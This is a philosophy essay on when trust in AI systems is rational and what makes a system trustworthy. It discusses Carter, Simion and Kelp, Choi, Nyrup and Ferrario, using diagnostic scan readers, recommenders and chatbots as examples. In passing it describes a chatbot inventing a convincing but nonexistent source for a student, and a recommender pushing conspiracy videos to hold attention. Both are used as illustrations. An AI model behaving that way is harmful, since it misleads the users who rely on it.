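A defender of the Simple View might say that the first doctor has an excuse but no justification. A guest who takes the wrong coat home from a party because it looks exactly like their own should not have taken it, but we wouldn't blame them. Similarly, perhaps the doctor should not have trusted the reader, and the trial report only explains why we don't blame the doctor.

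Carter mentions a distinction of Timothy Williamson's that could support this reply. A belief that falls short of knowledge is a local failure, a defect in that one belief. A global failure is a mind's tendency to form such beliefs too readily. Carter suggests a similar distinction for trust. The first doctor's trust would then be a local failure in someone whose habits of trusting are otherwise good. A careless colleague who trusted the same reader because its screens looked modern would have both failures. This explains why the two seem so different, even though neither one's trust is rational on the Simple View.

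The reply has difficulty explaining a doctor who refuses to trust the reader. Suppose a third doctor reads the same report, finds no fault with it, and orders every biopsy anyway because of a dislike of computers. This refusal seems irrational, since it disregards strong evidence and, as far as this doctor can tell, puts patients through unnecessary procedures. If both refusing and trusting are irrational, a doctor with this report has no rational option. If refusing is rational and trusting is not, the doctor who ignored the evidence was more rational than the doctor who followed it. One could accept either result, and some philosophers think that norms do sometimes conflict in this way. But either is a lot to accept just to preserve a use of the word "rational", when one could say that the first doctor's trust was rational but mistaken.

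### Does "rational" mean successful?

The defender could agree that the doctor reasoned perfectly well and say that "rational trust" means trust that succeeds or is well placed. Carter's *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* gives the most developed account of successful trust. Carter models trust on performances that have an aim, such as archery. A person is competent at trusting if they are disposed to trust successfully often enough under suitable conditions, and their trust is *apt* if it succeeds because of that competence.

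How often someone must succeed to count as competent depends on the activity. A baseball player who hits safely about 30% of the time may be competent, but a cyclist who falls off more than half the time is not. The conditions must also be suitable. A drunk driver still has the skill of driving but is in no shape to use it, and a sober driver on an icy road is in good shape but badly situated. Carter thinks people manipulated into trusting are similarly in bad shape. One example is someone who takes medical advice from an impostor whom even the most cautious person could not have detected. Such a failure doesn't count against their competence, just as speeding because pranksters altered a sign doesn't make someone a bad driver.

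The first doctor's situation is much like this, except that the cause was a mix-up rather than deception. Carter's account therefore explains well why the episode doesn't make the doctor a poor judge of what to trust, even though this act of trust was not apt. It is less clear that the act was competent on that account, because the conditions in which the doctor's competence normally works were missing.

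The defender would be mistaken to equate rational trust with successful trust. The second doctor's reader is excellent but still mislabels five spots in every 100. The doctor's trust is unsuccessful on those five occasions, but nobody would call it irrational. The first doctor's reader is untrustworthy but right about 70 spots in every 100, so trust in it succeeds most of the time if success takes only a correct label. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Carter rules out these successes by requiring the other party to succeed *through* being trustworthy, which the faulty reader never does, but trust in the excellent reader can still be rational and unsuccessful.

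"Well placed" is a better candidate for the meaning of "rational" than "successful". The second doctor's trust is well placed even on the five bad occasions, because the reader is trustworthy, while the first doctor's trust is misplaced even on the 70 good ones. But if "rational" means only "well placed", the Simple View becomes the correctness reading, which Coleman could accept without changing the formula.

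The Simple View would be more interesting if "rational" meant "apt". Apt trust requires both a trustworthy system and a competent truster, so it excludes the first doctor, the careless colleague and anyone who ignores the jokester's evidence. But within Carter's account, competence is closer than aptness to what people ordinarily mean by rationality, because it concerns how the truster goes about trusting.

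### Moving the requirement to the user's beliefs

The remaining option is to change the requirement so that trust is rational only if the user justifiably believes that the system is trustworthy. This evidence reading gives the expected verdict in every case so far. The two careful doctors can both be rational, but the careless colleague cannot, nor can someone who trusts the jokester's victim against all the evidence.

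Anyone who thinks that trust is a kind of belief has a further reason to accept this requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on such accounts, a person who is rationally entitled to believe that someone is trustworthy is also entitled to trust them. Simion and Kelp cite this entry, which Simion wrote with Carter, in a footnote to the phrase "rational trust". The entry is a survey and doesn't endorse the accounts it describes, but it does show that, on one leading family of views, rational trust depends on what the truster is entitled to believe.

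The new requirement may be too strict for trust between people. Small children trust their parents without being able to weigh evidence about them. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while suspecting that the teenager will misuse it, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this *therapeutic* trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it might be rational as a means of building a trusting relationship, even though the parents don't believe that the teenager will use the car responsibly this time. If so, it is also a counterexample to the Simple View, and one that involves no misleading evidence, since the parents may know that the teenager is not yet trustworthy. This reason for trusting doesn't apply to the scan reader, because a doctor's trust won't make it better at finding tumours.

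The requirement of justified belief therefore holds up well for AI systems. Adopting it means giving up the Simple View as stated, because it places the condition on the user instead of the system. Trustworthiness is still important because the user needs evidence of it, but someone who trusts an untrustworthy system is no longer necessarily irrational.

### Warranted trust in computer science

Computer scientists have made a similar distinction without framing it in terms of rationality. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* defines a model as trustworthy with respect to a "contract", such as giving correct diagnoses, if the model can keep to it. A user's trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. Users can trust an untrustworthy model, but that trust is always unwarranted.

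The paper illustrates this with a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Polished interfaces and good models often go together, because well-funded projects can afford both. But if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted. To test for warranted trust, the paper proposes that researchers measure how much users trust a model, change how good the model is, perhaps by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure the trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

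The first doctor fails this test. If someone made the reader even worse with new patients but it still did well on the scans from its training, the trial would produce the same report and the doctor would trust it as before. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* also holds that trust based on a model's past behaviour is warranted only if the evaluation is trustworthy too, which requires test cases that resemble the ones the user will face. The trial did not meet this requirement. On this approach, one can criticise the trial and call the doctor's trust unwarranted without suggesting that the doctor was irrational.

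However, the experiment tests something slightly different from the definition. Suppose a trial overstates every reader's accuracy by 25 percentage points, so that it reports 95% for a reader that is right 70% of the time. If the reader's true accuracy fell to 50%, the trial would report 75%, and the doctor would stop trusting it. The doctor's trust responds to the reader's quality, so by the experimental test it is warranted to some degree. But the reader was never good enough for the task, so the trust could not have been caused by its trustworthiness. The experiment can show whether users' trust rises and falls with a system's quality. To find out whether users trust the system too much, researchers would also have to decide how good it needs to be.

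### Trusting a good system for bad reasons

Suppose the careless colleague, who chooses scan readers by the look of their screens, happens to choose the one that is right 95 times in 100. The reader is trustworthy, so the colleague's trust meets the Simple View's condition, and the patients will do as well as the second doctor's. But the colleague has no good reason to trust the reader. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* would classify this trust as unwarranted, even though it will not be betrayed. Carter would call it successful but incompetent.

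The Simple View allows for this, since it makes trustworthiness necessary but not sufficient for rational trust, but the case still weakens it. The careless colleague meets the Simple View's condition and the first doctor does not, yet nearly everyone would say the first doctor's trust was more rational. The difference must lie in how the two handled their evidence, as Coleman and Hardin argue.

Trust can also succeed by luck when the truster has done everything right. In an example from Carter, Inspector Pazzi is hunting an art thief and asks for help from Dr Fell, a museum curator who has always been trustworthy. The thief is Fell's lover, so Fell tosses a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi, and it lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi trusted competently, but the trust succeeded because of the coin. Similarly, a fault could make a scan reader assign labels at random for one afternoon, and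 it could happen to label a patient's spot correctly. Whether the Simple View permits the doctor's trust that afternoon depends on whether a system with an excellent long-term record counts as trustworthy while it is malfunctioning.

In another case the outcome is good and no luck is involved. Simion and Willard-Kyle describe George, who agrees to look after a dog. He is not trustworthy at this, but his parents go to great lengths to make sure he does it. Simion and Willard-Kyle conclude that trust in George is not fully successful, even though he does what he was supposed to do. Now suppose a radiologist quietly corrects the faulty reader's labels before they reach the doctor, so that 95 of every 100 spots labelled harmless are harmless. The doctor, who doesn't know about the radiologist, expects a balance of +5 per patient and gets it. By Coleman's rule, the doctor is right to cancel the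 biopsies whether one uses the doctor's estimate or the true rate. On the Simple View, the doctor's trust in the reader is still not rational, because the reader on its own is right only 70 times in 100. The doctor is right about how accurate the labels are but wrong about why, which matters on the Simple View but not under Coleman's rule. The doctor may discover the mistake only when the hospital moves the radiologist to another department.

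## Trustworthiness as meeting obligations set by function

The Simple View makes rational trust depend on trustworthiness, so it is incomplete without an account of what makes a system trustworthy. Simion and Kelp propose that a system is trustworthy when it has a strong enough disposition to meet its obligations, and that its obligations come from its function. If a system's function is to find tumours in scans, then it ought to find them, and the stronger its disposition to do so, the more trustworthy it is.

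### The trouble with lists

Simion and Kelp offer their account as an improvement on the lists of desirable features that companies and governments publish. One of the best known lists, written by an expert group that the European Commission set up, has seven requirements. Roughly, people should oversee AI systems, someone should be accountable for them, and the systems should be technically safe, protect private data, be transparent, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment.

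Simion and Kelp would object to such a list even if it had been right about every AI system so far, because its makers give no reason for choosing those features. The missing reason matters in practice because people draw up lists with familiar systems in mind. A hospital that followed one could buy an untrustworthy system of a new kind because it had every listed feature, or reject a good one because it lacked a feature that systems of its kind don't need.

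Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, make the same complaint but give a different answer. They argue that a trustworthy AI system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts about the decisions it informs, and comes with public evidence of both. They apply this only to systems that help people decide whether someone qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment, as a bank does when it considers a loan. They count other systems, such as a car's satnav, as neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Simion and Kelp want a single account that also covers satnavs, factory robots and self-driving cars.

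### Hawley's commitments

An account this broad can't require goodwill or good character, which software may not have. Fei Song keeps the goodwill requirement and concludes that no current AI system is trustworthy. The philosopher Katherine Hawley offers a more promising starting point in *How to be trustworthy*, where she says that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A trustworthy person accepts commitments carefully and then fulfils them, and it doesn't matter whether they do so out of kindness, pride or fear of embarrassment.

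Software does not make promises, but Simion and Kelp consider whether its designers' intentions could determine what it is "committed" to. They think this gives the wrong result when the design is bad. Suppose the designers of a cancer diagnostic system leave out the ability to recognise the simplest and most common tumours. The system does everything it was designed to do, so it has no unfulfilled commitments and counts as being as trustworthy as a system that recognises those tumours. If the designers also added a line of code that makes the system crash whenever it encounters a common tumour, it would fulfil that commitment by crashing.

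Hawley answers the parallel problem about people by arguing that taking on a role commits a person to accepting further commitments. A doctor who never promised to look at a patient's X-ray may be committed to looking at it simply by being the patient's doctor. Perhaps a system likewise has certain commitments just because it is a cancer diagnostic system. Simion and Kelp reply that individual products have design plans but general kinds of product do not. If a system's commitments come from its design, then belonging to the general kind "cancer diagnostic system" cannot give it a commitment that its own design lacks.

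This reply works only if commitments must come from a design plan. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, builds on Hawley's idea without that restriction. Ferrario treats a system's commitments as "contracts", which are documented requirements such as keeping accuracy above 90% or keeping false positives in every demographic group to at most 7.5%. Designers usually write the contracts, translating principles set by governments, companies and research groups. A professional standard for cancer diagnostic software could therefore commit every such system to recognising common tumours, whatever its designers intended. But Ferrario notes that many AI systems, including those that predict sepsis, have no industry standards. A standard can also be bad, in which case the original problem arises again at the level of the standard.

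Simion and Kelp's last objection is that Hawley's account makes it too easy to be trustworthy by doing nothing. They imagine a self-driving car that refuses to take on a commitment to drive to City Hall, or anywhere else. It never breaks a commitment, but it is surely less trustworthy than a car that accepts the journey and occasionally fails to finish it. That judgment about the car is convincing. However, if being a self-driving car already brings a commitment to take passengers where they ask to go, then the car breaks that commitment every time it refuses a request. So this objection, too, depends on whether a commitment account can explain what systems of a given kind ought to do, which Simion and Kelp think functions explain better.

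### Degrees, thresholds and context

Simion and Kelp first define trustworthiness at a single task. A system is *maximally trustworthy* at a task if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations to do that task. Its degree of trustworthiness depends on how close it comes to this maximum. Hardly anything reaches the maximum, so when people call something trustworthy without qualification, they mean it comes close enough for present purposes.

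The context of the conversation determines both which tasks are relevant and how close is close enough. Simion and Kelp call these *breadth* and *depth*. If someone calls Ann a trustworthy physician, the relevant tasks include diagnosing illnesses and prescribing medication, but the exact selection may differ depending on whether the speakers are Ann's patients or people with a stake in the hospital. In symbols, let *t*(S, φ) be the degree to which a system S is trustworthy at a task φ, and let θ(c, φ) be the threshold for that task in context c. Then "S is trustworthy" is true in c if

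*t*(S, φ) > θ(c, φ) for every task φ that is relevant in c.

Simion and Kelp also allow several alternative sets of tasks, so that people can be trustworthy in different ways. A person who passes every threshold in one set is trustworthy.

Suppose radiologists discuss the same scan reader in two meetings. In one, they want to use it to decide which scans to look at first, and in the other, they want to cancel biopsies on its advice. The numbers below are invented, because Simion and Kelp do not say how to measure the strength of a disposition.

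| Task | Reader's degree | Threshold for ordering the scans | Threshold for cancelling biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spots | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Measuring spots | 0.94 | not relevant | 0.90 |
| Telling harmless spots from cancers | 0.92 | not relevant | 0.98 |

"The reader is trustworthy" is true in the meeting about ordering scans but false in the meeting about biopsies, because the reader falls short at one relevant task there, and doing well at the other two doesn't make up for it. Ferrario's version of trustworthiness instead combines a system's capabilities into a single level, so a small loss of accuracy may not matter if the system is still safe and robust.

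Simion and Kelp tie the threshold for trustworthiness to the context of whoever is calling the system trustworthy, who may not be the person trusting it. This complicates the Simple View. Suppose a doctor has begun to cancel biopsies on the AI reader's advice, while two managers are discussing how well it orders the scans. The managers can truly say that the reader is trustworthy, but they can't conclude that the doctor's trust meets the condition for being rational, because the doctor is trusting the reader with something else, at higher stakes. The Simple View therefore needs to specify whose context counts, and the obvious choice is the truster's.

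### How functions create obligations

The obligations in these definitions come from functions, which Simion and Kelp introduce with the example of the human heart. Hearts pumped blood in our ancestors, which benefited them and partly explains why hearts still exist. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's *etiological function*, meaning what things of its kind did in the past that explains why they still exist. Given this function, a heart should beat at a certain rate, and when it does so while connected to arteries and veins in the normal way, it should pump blood. A heart that fails to do this is malfunctioning. We can say this without supposing that the heart has a mind, and Simion and Kelp think the same is true of AI systems.

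Artefacts also have *design functions*, which are what their makers intend them to do. A design function doesn't require a history of success. Simion and Kelp mention the Museum of Failed Inventions, which is full of objects that never did what their inventors intended. Successful artefacts usually have both kinds of function. A knife's maker intended it to cut, and knives still exist partly because earlier knives cut well enough to benefit their users.

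The two kinds of function can set conflicting norms, usually because a designer has chosen a way for the item to work that isn't reliable. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological norms then override the design norms. They argue that a functional item's most important feature is that it reliably fulfils its function, and that only working in the etiologically proper way ensures this. They add that when people discover a more reliable way for an artefact to work, later designs tend to adopt it.

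The override gives the intended verdict on the diagnostic system that misses common tumours. The system meets all of its design norms, but it belongs to a kind, cancer diagnostic systems, that people continue to build partly because such systems recognise tumours. It therefore has an etiological obligation to recognise common tumours, which it fails to meet. A normal diagnostic system meets more of its obligations and so is more trustworthy, even though both systems work as designed.

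This explanation is attractive, but it depends on history. Suppose the flawed system had been the first cancer diagnostic system. No earlier ones would have recognised tumours, so it would have had no etiological function, and nothing would have overridden its design norms. It would apparently have been trustworthy, even though it would have missed the same tumours. Simion and Kelp could say that the first system belongs to an older, broader kind, such as diagnostic methods in general, which also includes microscopes and X-ray machines. Doctors have kept those methods because they help to find disease.

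That reply raises the question of which kind a system belongs to. Ferrario points out that one can describe an AI system's function in more or less detail, and each added detail picks out a narrower kind, from systems that make predictions to those that predict cancer from scans to those that predict a particular rare cancer from scans. Ferrario thinks that no single level of detail is correct and that the choice can depend on one's purposes. This flexibility does little harm to Ferrario's project of specifying when two AI systems count as the same, but it is a bigger problem for an account of obligations. A system that detects only rare tumours malfunctions if it is a cancer diagnostic system but works perfectly if it is a rare-tumour detector. Simion and Kelp can appeal to history again and ask whether hospitals have kept rare-tumour detectors as a separate kind of tool. But a manufacturer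 that wants its product to count as trustworthy has an incentive to describe the product's kind narrowly.

### Doing more than duty requires

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, argues that trustworthiness can't depend on obligations alone. He compares two devices with equally strong dispositions to navigate vehicles, where only device A has an obligation to navigate. On Simion and Kelp's definition, only A's disposition contributes to its trustworthiness. To Choi, device B seems at least as trustworthy as A at navigating, and perhaps more so, because its navigating is *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond what it is obliged to do.

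Choi expects Kelp and Simion to answer with a test from their earlier work, on which failing to do something bears on trustworthiness only if someone could properly feel betrayed by it. Ann usually buys her morning coffee at the local shop. If she doesn't buy it one day, the owner may be disappointed but has no right to feel betrayed, because Ann had no obligation to come, and her trustworthiness is not in question. The same would then be true of anyone who fails to do something supererogatory. Choi thinks betrayal is a poor test, even for obligations. Suppose that rich people ought to give money to the poor, although the poor have no right to it. If a rich person gives nothing, it would be out of place for a poor person to feel betrayed, but the rich person has still failed to meet an obligation. So even by Kelp and Simion's standards, an omission can bear on trustworthiness when nobody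 could properly feel betrayed by it.

Kelp and Simion answer differently. Some philosophers deny that any action is supererogatory and regard the supposed examples as ordinary obligations. Others think these cases involve an obligation, but one that nobody should enforce or that people have an excuse for not meeting. On both views, someone who does more good also meets more obligations, so the account can count them as more trustworthy. Kelp and Simion think only a third view, on which there is no obligation at all, might be a problem for their account, and they reject it.

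Kelp and Simion also doubt that supererogation, or doing more than one is obliged to do, makes anyone more trustworthy. Two nurseries have identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker at the end of each week. Parents may reasonably prefer that nursery, but it isn't more trustworthy. If it served more fruit instead, it might well seem more trustworthy. Kelp and Simion attribute this to moral and social norms that require nurseries to give children healthy food, so the extra fruit isn't really supererogatory. They suggest that if the nursery served far too much fruit, it would no longer seem more trustworthy.

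The fruit example works because people run nurseries, and moral norms apply to people. Kelp and Simion hold that AI systems have only the obligations that come from their functions, so they can't appeal to a hidden moral obligation for device B to navigate. They have to treat B's navigating like the stickers, as something that makes B worth having but not more trustworthy. That seems right for a small extra, but navigating is all that B's users want from it. If B has guided a driver home every night for a year, it is strange to tell the driver that B is not trustworthy at navigating on the grounds that nobody made or kept it for that purpose.

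### Do functions create obligations?

Choi's other objection is that having a function does not create an obligation to perform it. A bioengineer might create a human being whose mind is set on a lifetime of navigating vehicles, and this person might survive thanks to their skill at it. They would then have something very much like a design function and an etiological function, but they would have no obligation to navigate and could take up gardening without doing wrong. Choi sees no reason to think a satnav is different.

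Choi considers three ways to fill the gap on Simion and Kelp's behalf. The first is that a satnav might have a positive attitude towards navigating well. That would make it rational for the satnav to navigate, as it is rational for anyone to pursue their goals, but not obligatory. The second is that a robot must protect its own existence, as in one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and does so by being useful. But one would have to explain why a robot ought to protect its existence, and the argument would not apply to a satnav that will continue to exist whether it works or not. The third is that a satnav might flourish by exercising its core capacity, as some philosophers think humans flourish by exercising theirs. Choi argues that Simion and Kelp can't say this, because they think talk of virtue is too closely tied to human beings to apply to AI.

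Kelp and Simion reply that Choi has misdescribed their view. They hold that a thing with a function ought to fulfil it when functioning normally in normal conditions, not in all circumstances. A satnav that nobody installs violates no obligation by failing to guide anyone, because it isn't in normal conditions. The same is true of a satnav in a car that nobody drives, which is in normal conditions but isn't functioning.

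This clarifies the view but doesn't answer Choi, because the bioengineered navigator can be healthy, alert and able to navigate, and still have no obligation to do so. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, suggests a better defence. Many human obligations depend on psychology, such as those that come from making agreements, and AI systems don't have these. But Simion and Kelp need only the sense in which a heart *ought* to pump blood. To deny that AI systems have obligations in this sense, a critic must deny either that they have functions or that functions create norms, and Carter thinks neither denial is worth its drawbacks. In this thin sense, it is harmless to say that the navigator ought to navigate. It means only that a navigator who doesn't navigate isn't doing what the bioengineer made them for, which is true but gives them no moral reason to navigate. I think the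 defence succeeds only by using "obligation" to mean the standard of working properly.

### The recommender that spreads conspiracy theories

Carter's own worry is how far the account extends. A scan reader has a *representational* function, which is to get something right about the world. Its developers train it against correct answers, and doctors keep using it because it is accurate. Many AI systems have other kinds of function. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode writes computer programs, and it succeeds if they solve the problem. YouTube's recommender chooses videos that will keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. It favours a video that is more likely to keep a viewer on the site over one that is closer to what they have been watching. Carter cites research suggesting that this has led YouTube to recommend conspiracy videos out of proportion to what viewers search for.

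Carter thinks these systems create a dilemma for Simion and Kelp. If only representational functions create the obligations that matter to trustworthiness, AlphaCode can't be trustworthy, however good its programs are. If other functions count too, YouTube's recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it does everything it should to keep people watching, even if it keeps showing them conspiracy theories. Carter thinks this second result is so implausible that Simion and Kelp would do better to count only representational functions. But then they can't distinguish AlphaCode from the recommender, since neither has a representational function. Rune Nyrup, another of their critics, also objects that the recommender comes out as too trustworthy on their account.

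Kelp and Simion agree that AlphaCode should be able to count as trustworthy, so they let every function set obligations. Their account is mainly about trustworthiness at particular tasks. If the recommender is maximally disposed to keep people watching, it is maximally trustworthy *at keeping people watching*, which they think is the right result. It isn't trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories or at doing the morally right thing, because it has no function of doing either and so no obligation to.

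A critic might say that the recommender still isn't a trustworthy AI system overall. Kelp and Simion answer that "trustworthy" here works as it does in "trustworthy gang member". A gang member's readiness to kill promptly on the boss's orders counts towards his being a trustworthy one, even though the killing is abhorrent. Similarly, a trustworthy recommender can do a great deal of harm.

The comparison is apt, but it is the boss who trusts the gang member. Nobody would tell the victims, without qualification, that the gang member is trustworthy. Kelp and Simion could make more of this than they do, because their definition lets the speakers' interests determine which tasks are relevant. When YouTube's managers discuss the recommender, the relevant task may be keeping people watching. The relevant tasks include not leading a child towards falsehoods when parents discuss whether to let the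 child use it alone. In the parents' conversation, "the recommender is trustworthy" is false on Kelp and Simion's account, because the recommender has no obligation to avoid leading the child towards falsehoods.

The rule that etiological norms override design norms causes a more serious difficulty. Suppose the designers of a new recommender sincerely intend it to inform people, and it does so but loses some viewers. Companies have kept using recommenders because they hold viewers' attention, so holding attention is their etiological function. The rule therefore implies that the new recommender is malfunctioning and is less trustworthy than an ordinary one that keeps its viewers by feeding them conspiracy theories. This verdict is wrong. The rule gave the right verdict about the diagnostic system because that system's etiological function served the patients, but etiological functions don't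 always serve the people whose trust is in question.

The recommender also complicates Simion and Kelp's explanation of the lists. They say that AI systems should be safe, just and beneficent *insofar as* this is part of their functioning properly. Societal well-being is one of the European expert group's seven requirements, but a recommender can hold people's attention without contributing to it. On Simion and Kelp's account, then, that requirement doesn't belong on the list for recommenders. Their explanation of why the listed features make systems trustworthy therefore implies that some of these features don't do so for every system. That may be correct, but it is hardly what the officials who wrote the lists meant by trustworthy AI.

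### Obligations from social practices

Nyrup agrees that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations but disagrees about where those obligations come from. According to Kelp and Simion, Nyrup proposes that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that *should* govern the social practices it takes part in, such as diagnosing patients or lending money. These are the norms that would best allow the practice to achieve its overall social function. The obligations of an AI system that reads scans would then depend on everything medical diagnosis is for, which may include more than finding tumours.

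Kelp and Simion doubt that this helps with the recommender. If the social function of the practice is to recommend videos that people will watch, the recommender may serve it perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Nyrup recognises that some practices have unjust ends and suggests, as a possible remedy, defining social practices as patterns of behaviour that benefit everyone or that let people hold each other properly accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that recommending videos on YouTube might then not be a social practice, in which case Nyrup's account would give the recommender no obligations.

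Kelp and Simion also consider a stronger version, on which AI systems become subject to moral norms by taking part in social practices. The recommender would then be untrustworthy, but moral norms would also apply to far too many things, since all sorts of artefacts and natural objects take part in social practices. Nyrup limits the proposal to things that play human-like roles. Kelp and Simion reply that factory machines took over roles from human workers, and they find it implausible that those machines are subject to moral norms. In their view, moral norms govern how *people* use AI systems. The recommender's harm is a reason for people to use it with caution, change it, or stop using it, but it does not affect how trustworthy the recommender is.

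Their first reply depends on describing the practice narrowly. What the recommender does can be described as "recommending watchable content", but it has also taken over some of the work of newspaper editors and librarians, whose practices exist partly to inform the public. It does badly by the standards of those practices. Nyrup's account therefore has the same problem with practices that Simion and Kelp's has with kinds, and neither account gives a rule for choosing the right description.

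The point about factory machines is weaker than it looks. Blaming a welding robot for injuring someone would be absurd, but it makes sense to say that the robot ought to stop when a worker steps in front of it, even if its only function is to weld and its designers gave no thought to workers. Simion and Kelp apply the same thin "ought" to hearts. If a thing's function can give it obligations even though it has no conscience, perhaps its place in a workshop can too.

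### The user's task and the system's task

The Simple View and the reply about the recommender together imply that trust in a system is rational only for tasks at which the system is trustworthy, and the task the user cares about may not be one of them.

Suppose a viewer wants to find out whether a vaccine is safe, watches one video about it, and lets YouTube's recommender choose the rest. The viewer is trusting the recommender to inform them, but its function is to keep people watching. It therefore isn't trustworthy at informing them, and the viewer's trust isn't rational, however well the recommender performs its function. Performing it well may even make matters worse, because the viewer may take the fact that every video is gripping as a sign that the recommender is choosing well. Even a viewer who wants only to be entertained may be trusting it with the wrong task, since people also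 keep watching things that make them angry.

The same gap can appear in a hospital. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines an AI system that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department into high and low priority. The hospital uses it to help save as many years of life as possible with the resources available. An elderly patient may trust the system to judge how urgently *they* need treatment, but a system that serves the hospital's aim might give priority to a younger patient with more years to gain. If the system consistently serves that aim, the hospital's managers can rationally trust it with their task, but the elderly patient can't rationally trust it with theirs, even though both are trusting it to "set the right priorities".

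Users therefore need to know a system's function, which can be hard to find out. The European Union's AI Act offers a starting point because, as Ferrario explains, it classifies many systems by their *intended purpose*. This is the use that the provider intends and describes in its documentation, including the context and conditions of use. If that purpose changes, the Act treats the system as new and requires a new assessment. A doctor could check the documentation to see whether the makers of a scan reader intended it for deciding on biopsies or only for drawing attention to spots.

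An intended purpose is a design function, however, and on Simion and Kelp's account the etiological function takes precedence if the two conflict. A company might describe its recommender as a tool for discovering videos that people will value, and its engineers might intend it to be one, but viewers would still have to ask why companies keep such recommenders running. The reasons involve advertising revenue and past business decisions, which viewers usually know much less about than the company does. Knife users are in a better position, because people have kept making knives for their usefulness to the people who use them.

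### Systems with no single function

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT make it still harder to identify a function. Ferrario describes ChatGPT's core technical function as generating text from prompts, but asks what its intended purpose is and suggests answering questions, automating work, providing comfort on a bad day, or possibly all of these. Other writers give more definite answers, but they disagree. Carter, writing about the ChatGPT of early 2023, says that its developers optimised it for fluent conversation and that fluency takes priority over accuracy if the two conflict. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that the designers of a large language model intend it to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries.

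On Simion and Kelp's account, we have to settle what a chatbot's function is before we can say whether an answer counts against its trustworthiness. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a source and it invents a convincing article that doesn't exist. The chatbot has worked perfectly if its function is to generate text from prompts or to converse fluently, but it has failed to meet an obligation if its function is to give true and relevant answers.

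Simion and Kelp can attribute several functions to a chatbot. People use chatbots to write programs, draft letters, study for exams and pass the time, and companies continue to offer them because people find them useful for all these things, so each use could be an etiological function with its own obligations. Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness one task at a time, so a chatbot could be trustworthy at drafting letters but not at giving legal advice. Having many functions is no more of a problem for their account in the case of a chatbot than in the case of a physician who both diagnoses and prescribes.

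The functions can conflict, though. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may ask a chatbot who was in the wrong. A comforting answer may not be true, and chatbots may still exist partly because they give comforting answers and partly because they give true ones. The rule that etiological norms override design norms doesn't resolve this conflict, because both norms are etiological. Philosophers also disagree about how much etiological functions can explain in AI. Some use them to work out what the internal states of AI models represent, and *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) challenges that approach. Simion and Kelp need only the function of the whole system, which is easier to establish than the function of a pattern of activity inside it, but they too have to say which parts of a system's history determine its function.

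New uses are the hardest case. Choi imagines an artificial general intelligence that acquires new functions by interacting with its surroundings. Its designers didn't intend these functions, and they don't explain why it exists. Current chatbots come close to this. Suppose a doctor gives a chest scan to a chatbot whose makers never intended it to read scans, and which nobody has used for that before. A careful trial then shows that it reads chest scans as well as the hospital's best dedicated reader. According to Simion and Kelp, the chatbot has no obligation to read scans, so it isn't trustworthy at reading them, and on the Simple View the doctor can't rationally trust it to. If enough hospitals used chatbots this way that it helped explain why companies keep offering them, reading scans would become one of the chatbot's etiological functions. The doctor's trust could then be rational, even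 though the chatbot's accuracy and the doctor's evidence of it hadn't changed.

Simion and Kelp could avoid this by describing the chatbot's function more broadly, as answering whatever its users ask. It would then have an obligation to read the scan correctly, but also to answer every other question users ask, and it will be much better at some than at others. Ferrario recommends that providers document the various functions of such systems and list, as far as possible, the uses they don't intend. That would tell the doctor whether the makers intend the chatbot to be used for reading scans. The doctor would still need the trial to find out how well it reads them.

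## Whether trustworthiness is more than reliability

Reliability is how often a system gets a given task right under stated conditions. If a chatbot can read scans as well as the best dedicated system and still not be trustworthy at it, then trustworthiness involves something besides reliability. A sceptic will say that a doctor only needs to know how often the chatbot is right.

### What will happen and what ought to happen

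The usual argument that trustworthiness and reliability differ starts from an example of Katherine Hawley's. Your colleague John brings too many sandwiches to work every day, and you eat the extra ones. After a few months you have good evidence that he will do the same tomorrow, and you may stop packing a lunch. But John has promised you nothing. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the colleague brings too much only because he misjudges quantities. If he brings a single sandwich on Friday, you will be disappointed, but you will have no grounds for complaint against him.

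Your expectation about John is *predictive*, meaning you expect something to happen. A *normative* expectation is the view that something ought to happen, whether or not it will. Hawley's example changes if you and John often eat together, he tells you his plans for tomorrow's lunch, and you say how much you are looking forward to it. He may then have taken on a commitment, and if he brings nothing, you can reasonably expect an apology. His record of bringing lunch could be the same in both versions.

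People can also have the normative expectation without the predictive one. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, describes Elizabeth, who has ordered food for an important work dinner. She learns, when it is too late to make other plans, that the delivery company is sincere but hopelessly incompetent. She still thinks the company ought to deliver on time, but she no longer believes it will, so she no longer trusts it to.

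Kelp and Simion use the sandwich case to explain how trust in AI differs from reliance. A long track record can entitle a doctor to predict that an AI system that reads scans will find tumours. To hold that it *ought* to find them, the doctor needs a norm, and they think the system's function supplies one. Suppose the system also outlines broken ribs, although nobody designed it to do that or kept it for that reason. The doctor may come to rely on the outlines, but as with John's sandwiches, there is no obligation to produce them.

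Tallant's own theory makes this harder to defend. On this theory, you trust something to do a task if you believe that it ought to do the task and would do it if called upon. But "ought" has several senses. "The ladder ought to take your weight" is a prediction, and trust in a ladder involves only this sense of "ought". Someone who thinks reliability is enough could say the same about trust in a scan reader.

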